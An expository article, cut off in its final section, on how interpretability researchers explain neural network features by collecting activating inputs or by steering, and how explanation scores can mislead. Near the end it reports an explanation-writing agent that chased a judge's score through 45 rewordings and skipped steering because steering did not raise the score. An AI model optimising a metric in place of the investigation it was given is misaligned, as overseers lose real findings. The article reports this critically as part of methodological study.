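# Passive probing and generative exploration: two ways to find out what a neural network feature does

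## Features and the two questions one can ask of them

A trained neural network is a very large set of numbers, and nothing in them indicates what any part of the network does. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out, usually by studying features. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's internal state, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. One feature may be active on French text, another on mistakes in computer code. Researchers try to give each feature they study an explanation, which is a short description in words, and they need a procedure for arriving at one.

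There are two common procedures for finding out what a feature does. In passive probing, the interpreter runs the network on many inputs without changing its computation and collects the inputs on which the feature is active. (The term is broader than "probing classifier", a small classifier that researchers train on internal states, which is only one tool for passive probing.) In generative exploration, the interpreter steers the network by changing the feature while the network runs, then reads the output. The two procedures can lead to different conclusions about the same feature.

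### The internal state of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds its result to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. If $x^{l}$ is the residual stream at one token before layer $l$, and $F_l$ stands for what that layer computes, then

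$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + F_l(x^{l}).$$

Attention layers also use the vectors of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the internal state that most work on features deals with.

After the last layer has added its result, the model rescales the final state, $x^{\text{final}}$, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token:

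$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\text{final}}).$$

Since the final state is a sum, one can split the logit of any candidate word into a share for each layer, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) does. A vector added to the residual stream halfway up affects the output in two ways. It reaches $W_U$ directly as part of this sum, and it also changes what the later layers compute, because they take the altered state as input.

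### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

The simplest candidates for features are the neurons of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write such a layer as a sum over its neurons. Leaving out constants, neuron $i$ contributes

$$a_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \phi(k_i \cdot x).$$

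The number $a_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The vector $k_i$, the key, determines when the neuron is active. The vector $v_i$, the value, is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced this reading and found that keys correlate with patterns in the training text and that values favour particular output tokens. Especially in the upper layers, those tokens tended to be likely to follow the pattern. A neuron's key and value are therefore often related, but they are separate sets of trained weights, and nothing in the formula requires them to be related.

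A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. In the residual stream, individual entries of the vector have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore study directions in the space. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypotheses that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal state, and that they fit in more concepts than the state has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to each other.

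If that is right, one needs a way to recover a very large number of overlapping directions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool. It is a small separate network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few features out of many thousands or millions. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature, and its decoder rebuilds the state from those activations:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

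ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. The encoder direction $e_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is. The decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature writes back into the state. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert,$$

where the left-hand term measures the reconstruction error and the sum, with weight $\lambda$, penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero on any given token.

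Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the state. An account of the model purely in terms of SAE features leaves out the unexplained remainder, $r = x - \hat{x}$, which can be sizeable.

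Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. They do not expect encoder directions to represent a concept cleanly, and they follow the usual practice of taking the decoder direction as the feature. Apart from the training objective, an SAE feature has the same form as the neuron formula, with $e_i$ in place of the key and $d_i$ in place of the value. Ye and colleagues scored neurons and SAE features on the eight metrics of SAEBench, a standard benchmark, and both fell into a similar range, with a small advantage for SAEs on some metrics. It therefore seems reasonable to use one word for both and apply the same methods to them.

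### Steering, ablation and vocabulary projection

To steer a model is to move its state along a feature's direction. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the plainest version, which adds a constant amount:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A common alternative is to clamp the feature, which means holding its activation at a chosen value $\alpha$ whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen spell out the steps. One computes all the activations, overwrites the one for feature $i$ with $\alpha$, decodes, and adds back the remainder $r$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Every other term cancels, which leaves

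$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i.$$

Clamping sets a feature to the same activation on every token, while adding shifts its activation by the same amount on every token, so the two have the same effect unless the feature was already active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives clamp values as multiples of the feature's largest activation on the SAE's training data, typically between −10 and 10.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the state. It is a clamp with $\alpha = 0$:

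$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so this experiment only makes sense on inputs where the feature is active.

Vocabulary projection needs no input at all. One treats the feature's own direction as if it were the final state, multiplies it by the output matrix, and looks up the tokens with the highest and lowest scores:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i).$$

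Many researchers call this the logit lens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) defines the logit lens more strictly, as the same operation applied to the whole residual stream at some layer, which gives what the model would predict if later layers added nothing. Vocabulary projection also ignores what later layers do, so it captures only the feature's direct effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, accordingly class the projection as correlational and reserve "causal" for methods that intervene while the model runs. They found that descriptions from the projection captured a feature's effect on the output less well in early layers than in late ones.

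### What activates a feature, and what it does

One can ask what makes a feature active and what the feature makes the model do. The answers can be very different. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but pushes the model's output towards war. The two answers fit together because the feature promotes the concept of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

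An interpreter who saw only the activating examples, the inputs on which the feature is most active, would probably label it "business competition". A colleague who then steered with it to get more talk about markets would get text about war instead. An interpreter who saw only the steered text would label the feature "war", and might wrongly expect it to be active on an account of a battle.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already turned this distinction into two tests, one for whether a neuron encodes a concept and one for whether the model uses it. Suppose the explanation of a neuron is "years between 2000 and 2003". The first test, called observational, checks whether the neuron is active on all strings that refer to those years and on no others. It counts against the explanation if the neuron is inactive on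 "2001" or active on "pizza".

For the intervention test, the experimenter picks a task that depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after Y is". The experimenter runs the model on the prompt with one year and replaces the neuron's activation with the value it had on a prompt with a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to match the other prompt.

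*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature for code errors. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid arguments, but inactive on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Templeton and colleagues note that these observations show that the feature responds to bugs but not what effect it has. A feature could respond reliably to something and have no function. To test for an effect, they gave the model correct code and clamped the feature to three times its maximum, and the model invented an error message.

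Whether an experiment generates something is a poor guide to which question it answers. Feature visualization, a technique from vision research, can start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a chosen neuron is strongly active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model write sentences that should activate a feature if its description is right. Both methods create new inputs but run the model under study on them without intervening in it, so the results show what activates the feature. Learning what the feature does requires changing the feature itself and observing the output.

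People also often want to make a narrower claim, that a feature helped produce one particular answer. Activation is weak evidence for this. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared how active each feature was with how much the output changed when they ablated it, and the correlation was only .12. Two prompts are a small sample, but the correlation is low enough that we shouldn't assume by default that the most active features are responsible. A steering experiment can't establish the claim either, because it only shows what a feature can do when someone turns it up. The direct test is to ablate the feature on the input in question.

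| Method | Detection: "it is active when X is present" | Causal effect: "raising it produces Y" | Use on a given input: "it contributed to this answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive probing | Yes | No | Only excludes it, if activation is zero |
| Vocabulary projection | No | Suggests a direct effect, untested | No |
| Steering | No | Yes, for the prompts and strengths tried | No |
| Ablation on that input | No | Shows the effect of removal there | Yes |

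### From dataset examples to the Golden Gate Bridge

Passive probing became routine in research on image classifiers. Researchers usually searched a collection of images for those that most activated a unit, called "dataset examples". *Feature Visualization* (2017) dates the idea of optimizing an image from scratch to 2009 and cites a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues that used dataset examples. Generative exploration gives researchers much more to read in models that write text than in classifiers, which output only a label.

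Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, applied both procedures to a single neuron. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of some 82 million Amazon product reviews, then checked which of its 4,096 units helped distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. One stood out. Its activations on film reviews fell into two well-separated groups, and a threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified the reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together.

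They then fixed the neuron at +1 or −1 at every step and generated text from the network. At +1 it produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it produced complaints about blank packages and broken goods, though with some positive sentences mixed in. The random samples they print are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, but in this case the results of the two procedures were consistent with each other.

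The best-known case since then is a feature from the 34-million-feature SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations in their data are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and that it is also active on pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in other languages. They set out to show separately that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour in a relevant way. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum, on a prompt where it is normally inactive, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The interpretation had come only from activating examples, so this experiment tested a prediction that could have failed.

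Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if someone asked the model how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll.

Even this feature's name is disputed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming features after their top examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues report that weaker activations include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Both observations can be true if weak activations far outnumber strong ones. The steering result cannot settle whether the name is good, because the dispute is about weak activations and the experiment clamped the feature at ten times the maximum recorded on ordinary text.

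## Describing a feature from the inputs that activate it

To describe a feature by passive probing, an interpreter chooses a corpus, records the feature's activations on it, selects some examples, writes an explanation that fits them, and checks the explanation against further examples. Researchers used to do all of this by hand, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of features. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Most later work follows the same basic procedure. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, an open-source library that has become a standard implementation.

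### Collecting examples and writing the explanation

The corpus matters because an interpreter learns nothing about a feature that the corpus never activates. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 10 million tokens of web text in passages of 256 tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% of the features in a layer were never active and 30% were active fewer than 200 times. The share that were never active fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, and to 1% with a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, even at 256 tokens. Some features that look "dead" would therefore activate on different text. Published explanations also come from very different corpora. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), lists web pages, chat logs, newspaper headlines and physics papers among the sources.

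The interpreter then stores the feature's activation at each token with the surrounding text. Delphi shows the explainer excerpts of 32 tokens, so it will probably explain poorly any feature that responds to something spread over a longer passage.

The next choice is which excerpts to look at. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the network and gave GPT-4 the 20 with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from top examples scored lower on average than explanations from examples sampled across the whole range of activations. For one feature, the top examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the explanation's accuracy at picking out active excerpts rose from 74% to 93%.

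Sampling widely can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the explanation written from the top examples, "descriptions of food", was 89% accurate, while the one written from the wider sample was a vague sentence about prepositions and possession that did little better than guessing. It seems sensible to write one explanation from each kind of sample and score both on the whole range, since explanations cost only about $200 per million features, according to Paulo and colleagues.

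A person or a language model writes the explanation by reading the excerpts, with the active tokens marked, and looking for what they share. Delphi also lists how strong each activation was. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 excerpts and found that more examples helped only slightly. Asking it to reason step by step made no significant difference. Explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, scored about as well as those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or by a human.

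### Scoring an explanation

All of the usual scores treat an explanation as a prediction about when the feature is active. In simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced, a language model gets the explanation and a text and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$\text{simulation score} = \operatorname{corr}(\hat a_t,\, a_t).$$

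Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that explanations for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, and it can score broad explanations too highly. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and has low recall, meaning that it misses some of the text on which the feature is active. The broader explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it also covers a lot of text on which the feature is inactive. A simulator that marked every "stop" could still get a high correlation, especially if most of the test excerpts activate the feature.

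Detection scoring uses both active and inactive excerpts. A language model reads the explanation and says, for each excerpt, whether the feature is active anywhere in it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the version in the SAEBench benchmark, which is plain accuracy over $M$ excerpts:

$$\text{detection score} = \frac{n_{\text{active}} + n_{\text{inactive}}}{M}.$$

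Here $n_{\text{active}}$ and $n_{\text{inactive}}$ are the numbers of active and inactive excerpts that the model classifies correctly. With equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, guessing gives 50%. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses ten of each per neuron. An ordinary dense network scored 56.5% on this test, while a network in which only a few neurons can be active at once scored 86.6%.

Fuzzing is the same kind of test for single tokens. The experimenter marks some tokens in each excerpt, correctly in some excerpts and wrongly in others, and the model identifies which markings fit the explanation. Running both tests helps because they fail in different ways. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A marked "is" is easy to match to this explanation, but nearly every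 English sentence contains such a verb, so the explanation doesn't help identify which sentences activate the feature.

Embedding scoring takes less compute. A small model turns the explanation and the excerpts into vectors, and the score measures whether the active excerpts lie closer to the explanation than the inactive ones do. Paulo and colleagues compared each method's scores with human ratings of 81 explanations and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.32 for embedding.

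One can also test an explanation on new text. A language model writes sentences that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and others that should not, and the experimenter runs both sets through the network. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, write the two results as

$$\text{Act} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)>\tau], \qquad \text{Bnd} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)\le\tau].$$

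$P$ is the set of sentences that should activate the feature, $B$ is a set of closely related sentences that should not, and $\tau$ is the threshold above which the feature counts as active. If Act is low, the explanation covers text that doesn't activate the feature, so it is too broad or leaves out a condition. If Bnd is low, the feature is active on text the explanation doesn't cover, so the explanation is too narrow.

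This test can only find what its sentences cover, so *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts for natural sentences of 15 to 30 words that vary in subject, phrasing and scenario. EleutherAI points out that a model given the explanation "stop" might write only sentences with "don't", and the test would then miss that "won't" also activates the feature.

### Inputs made to order

The generation test starts from an explanation. There are also ways to construct inputs before one has any idea what the feature is. In vision, the classic method is feature visualization, which looks for the image

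$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x\; \big[\,a_i(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation on image $x$ and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images. Without the penalty, the result is mostly high-frequency noise to which the network responds strongly but which never occurs in photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes the choice of penalty as a trade-off. A weak penalty avoids misleading correlations but gives images that have little to do with real use. A strong one gives realistic images, and then it can be unclear whether a detail comes from the network or from the penalty.

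Optimization's great advantage over a corpus is that it can separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. However, it usually produces only one extreme example. In *Feature Visualization*, one such image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimized several images at once and penalised similarity between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which pointed to fur texture instead. They then checked this against real photographs and found the unit was also active on a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

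This is harder in text because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be adjusted by a small amount. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) optimizes the input anyway and doesn't require the result to correspond to actual words. A simpler option is to try every token. Liu and colleagues' agent for interpreting SAE features puts each token of the vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and records the activation. For a single feature, the first pass and the average follow-up together processed 0.59 million token positions, compared with 4.72 million for a pass through their corpus. On 100 features, explanations that started from this evidence scored 88.5% (the harmonic mean of Act and Bnd) after revision, compared with 91.4% for those that started from corpus examples. The method also found activating tokens that were missing from the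 available corpus examples.

A bare template will miss a feature that needs context, such as one that activates on "stop" only after "don't". EleutherAI tests for context by placing an activating token among 19 random tokens and checking whether the feature still activates. If it almost always does, the feature responds to the token alone, and an explanation that mentions a topic is wrong. In GPT-2, a substantial share of early-layer features were of this kind.

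*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds a whole corpus from templates, with about 79,000 tokens in 13 kinds of text, including code, e-mail headers and Japanese. This guarantees that each kind of text is present, but the frequencies don't resemble those of real text, so it can't show what usually activates a feature.

### Dependence on the corpus

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran four collections of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the neurons in its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they were historical statements that began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher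 who saw only one of these sets would have had a confident explanation of the neuron. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

A clear pattern in a direction's top ten examples is poor evidence that the direction is a meaningful unit. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences, knowing which corpus each set came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons. In the control conditions, both found one in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

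Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's internal space, where each corpus occupies its own region and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be about similar things. The far end of almost any direction therefore falls in a cluster of related sentences, and the corpus determines which cluster. Annotators add to the problem. One found 27 patterns in 30 directions, and another found 30 patterns in 52.

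Researchers can test an explanation by writing it from one corpus and scoring it on another. Checking that the feature looks interpretable on both isn't enough, since neuron 221 would have passed that test. Paulo and colleagues report median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76 on two corpora, which shows that explanations work about equally well on either, but not that a given explanation written from one would work on the other. A mixed corpus is a weaker safeguard. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used sets of examples that each came from at least two parts of a diverse collection, and notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

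How badly this affects SAE features is unclear. The 2021 study covered 25 neurons and used one vector per sentence, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, which makes a different meaning in each corpus less likely. The check is still worth running because it takes little work.

### Clean top examples above a noisy remainder

The highest activations are a tiny part of what a feature does. In a 2026 study of Delphi's explanations, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the lower activations, more than 98% of the total, looked different from the top ones and much noisier. The disagreement over the Golden Gate Bridge feature was about this difference between the top activations and the rest.

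Scores can hide the problem if the test excerpts are also the ones that activate the feature most strongly. Bills and colleagues reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the most activating excerpts with random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) repeated the scoring with only random excerpts, and the scores were significantly lower, although SAE features still did better than the baselines. Paulo and colleagues scored explanations separately for each tenth of the activation range. Accuracy fell at weaker activations for every kind of explanation, and fell fastest for explanations written from top examples.

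An interpreter should therefore report the score by activation strength, and say in the explanation if it holds only for strong activations. Weak activations may show that the feature's meaning is broader than its name, as with "Buffy", or they may be noise. EleutherAI found that they tend to have less to do with the feature's apparent meaning, especially in smaller SAEs. A weak activation also adds little to the internal state at any one token. But if someone uses the feature as a detector, weak activations on irrelevant text are false alarms unless the threshold is high enough to exclude them.

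### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

Detection and fuzzing should catch explanations with the wrong scope, but they often miss overly broad ones because the inactive excerpts, which experimenters usually draw at random, are too easy to classify. If one excerpt in a thousand contains the word "stop", a hundred random excerpts have only about a 10% chance of containing it, so "the word 'stop'" will usually score as well as the correct explanation. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect it to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

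Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad. Huang and colleagues later applied their observational test to the most confident of these explanations and found that even these had high error rates.

The remedy is to use difficult negatives. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, scores several competing explanations, and revises them. *SAGE* (2025), another such agent, is also instructed to use at least one negative control. EleutherAI has tried taking negatives from text that activates another feature with a similar decoder direction.

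In one of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's cases, the first explanation linked a feature to knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting, but the controls showed that the feature responded to informal French. Their overall figures are less persuasive. A revised explanation ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote it. But up to four revisions competed with a single original, so a revision could have come first up to 80% of the time by chance.

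### Features that miss some of their own concept

An explanation can have the right scope while the feature itself is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on text similar to its activating examples. To measure it, they collected 15 activating examples, had a language model write ten new texts like them, and counted how many activated the feature:

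$$\text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_j)>0].$$

The model received no explanation, because with one, a failure could have come from either the explanation or the feature. To check that the failures were real, human raters judged the texts without knowing their source. They called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its activating examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

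Most features did well on this test. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The true shares may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that were no longer active on the shortened text. This left only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features. Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features.

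One known cause is feature absorption. Training penalises an SAE for having many features active at once, so a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra if a separate algebra feature is active there. The mathematics feature's activating examples would still all be about mathematics, so they wouldn't reveal that it is inactive on algebra. Anyone who wants to use a feature as a monitor, for example to detect harmful requests, should measure its sensitivity first, because a good explanation doesn't guarantee that the feature will be active on most such requests.

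### Concepts that occur together

Sentences usually involve several concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly may therefore share something other than the concept it encodes. In one of Parkhamchuk and Payne's examples, Delphi attributed a feature's activations to the preposition "on", but the feature responded to nouns related to television.

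If two concepts nearly always occur together in the corpus, neither more examples from it nor scores on held-out text will show which one a feature responds to. That requires writing inputs that contain one concept without the other. Parkhamchuk and Payne had an agent write pairs of sentences that differed only in the element being tested. One feature seemed to be about video, but it was inactive on the agent's sentences about music videos and turned out to respond to recorded evidence.

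The same test would be useful for the French feature. Its top revised explanation was still "informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts". Testing the feature on informal French about cooking and formal French about a broken printer would show whether troubleshooting belongs in the explanation.

### Good scores on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured these scores for networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the internal states, and ran the usual pipeline on 100 features per SAE. In the larger models, fuzzing scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained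 ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to nearly the level of guessing. This suggests that with ordinary inputs, where each word has its own consistent vector, the layers of a random network preserve enough of that consistency for an SAE to find features active on one particular word. Such features are easy to explain and score well, but they reflect the input text rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

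To tell the two apart, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the measure is the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

which is zero for a feature that is active on only one token. In trained networks it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random networks it stayed lower. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary, and they don't claim that SAEs on trained networks find nothing more than SAEs on random ones. Their point is that a high average score doesn't show that they do. Someone who reports such an average should also report it for a random version of the same network. For a single feature, EleutherAI's test with random surrounding tokens is a quick way to see whether there is anything to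 explain beyond a word.

### When human experts score worse than the pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne went through Delphi's explanations for the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They required an explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, stay short, allow for edge cases, have a clear scope and mention any clear effect on the output. By these criteria, 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) failed:

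- Seven had the wrong scope. Parkhamchuk and Payne call this a lack of sensitivity, but they mean the explanation and not the feature. (They also cite Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which the figures above contradict.)
- Seven described inputs when the feature was better described by its effect on the output.
- Two were factually wrong. One explained a feature as detecting short substrings, when it was active on tokens ending in "u".
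- Three were unclear or far too long. One used 89 words for what a person could put in 14.

They then built an agent to fix these faults. It could look at weaker activations, write test sentences, steer the model with the feature and revise its explanation. For comparison, human experts in interpretability wrote explanations with similar tools, including steering. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judged all three sets of explanations on the same 27 features, using Delphi's scoring.

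| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Mean | Features on which they scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The "so far" feature suggests that the experts' lower scores don't mean they were bad at describing features. Delphi's explanation was just the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and this explanation scored 59%.

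If half of the excerpts were active, as in Paulo and colleagues' set-up, a score of 97.5% means that the judge recognised at least 95% of the active excerpts from "so far" alone, so nearly all of them presumably contained that phrase. The expert's explanation also covers "so far", so a careful reader would have recognised those excerpts too. Even if the expert was wrong to add "thus far" and "to date", these phrases are uncommon in random text and would rarely have led that reader to accept an inactive excerpt. The loss of 38 points must therefore come mostly from the way the judge applied the explanation. Perhaps it matched the words "so" and "to", which are very common. If it accepted every active excerpt, it must also have accepted 82% of the inactive ones to score 59%.

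The example also shows that a more thorough description could have scored only slightly higher. "Thus far" and "to date" could account for at most the remaining 5% of the active excerpts, so covering them could have added no more than 2.5 points.

Another feature supports the same conclusion. An expert described it as responding to grammatical words in nonstandard uses. This description scored 30.5% on detection, although Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it held up in manual testing. An uninformative explanation should score about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the judge applied the description more or less backwards, or that the description itself was misleading.

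The embedding scores fit this reading, since they don't require a judge to follow instructions, and on them the experts almost tied with Delphi. But embedding scores agreed least with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, so the near-tie is weak evidence. No one outside the project confirmed that the experts' explanations were better, either. Rescoring the same explanations with a much stronger judge would test this reading. If the experts' scores rose sharply and Delphi's didn't, that would show that the problem was the original judge.

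Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence of a ceiling, meaning that many SAE features may have no clean one-sentence explanation. The experts' low scores give little support for this, because they don't show how high a score can go. The study has better evidence in its comparison of features by how their activation is spread over tokens. The best of the three explanations averaged 91.6% for features whose activation falls mostly on a single token, and 76.7% for those with the widest spread. Each group had only five features.

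The score mostly measures how easily a language model can apply an explanation as a rule for sorting excerpts. The agent's behaviour shows this most clearly. On one feature, it tested four theories and then tried 45 rewordings of its explanation to gain two percentage points. It rarely used steering, because the findings didn't raise its score. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. The score is the right measure if the explanation will serve as a filter, but it is a poor way to compare a careful explanation with a short one, and it shouldn't be the only target for an agent meant to investigate.

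Detection is also the wrong test for features that are best described by their output. For one such feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. To use the expert's explanation, the judge would have to guess where the model was about to write such a word. An explanation can therefore score high on detection and still miss what the feature mainly does. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are best described by their output, and Delphi doesn't use the tokens a feature promotes. An interpreter can fill that gap by running a vocabulary projection on every feature and steering with those whose promoted tokens form a clearer pattern than their activating examples do.

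## Steering with a feature and reading what the model writes

In generative exploration, an interpreter runs the model on some prompts, runs it again on the same prompts while steering with the feature, and looks for what the steered outputs share that the unsteered ones lack. Unlike passive probing, this doesn't require searching a corpus, but the interpreter has to choose how to change the internal state, at which layer and tokens, by how much, and on which prompts. Different choices can lead to different descriptions of the same feature.

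### Which vector and which operation

Researchers normally steer an SAE feature with its decoder direction and a neuron with its value vector. A little indirect evidence favors the decoder direction over the encoder direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model describe 64 features of Llama 3.1 8B from the vocabulary projection of either the decoder or the encoder direction. The descriptions correctly predicted what activates the feature in 27% of cases for decoder directions and 14% for encoder directions, although the margins of error overlapped.

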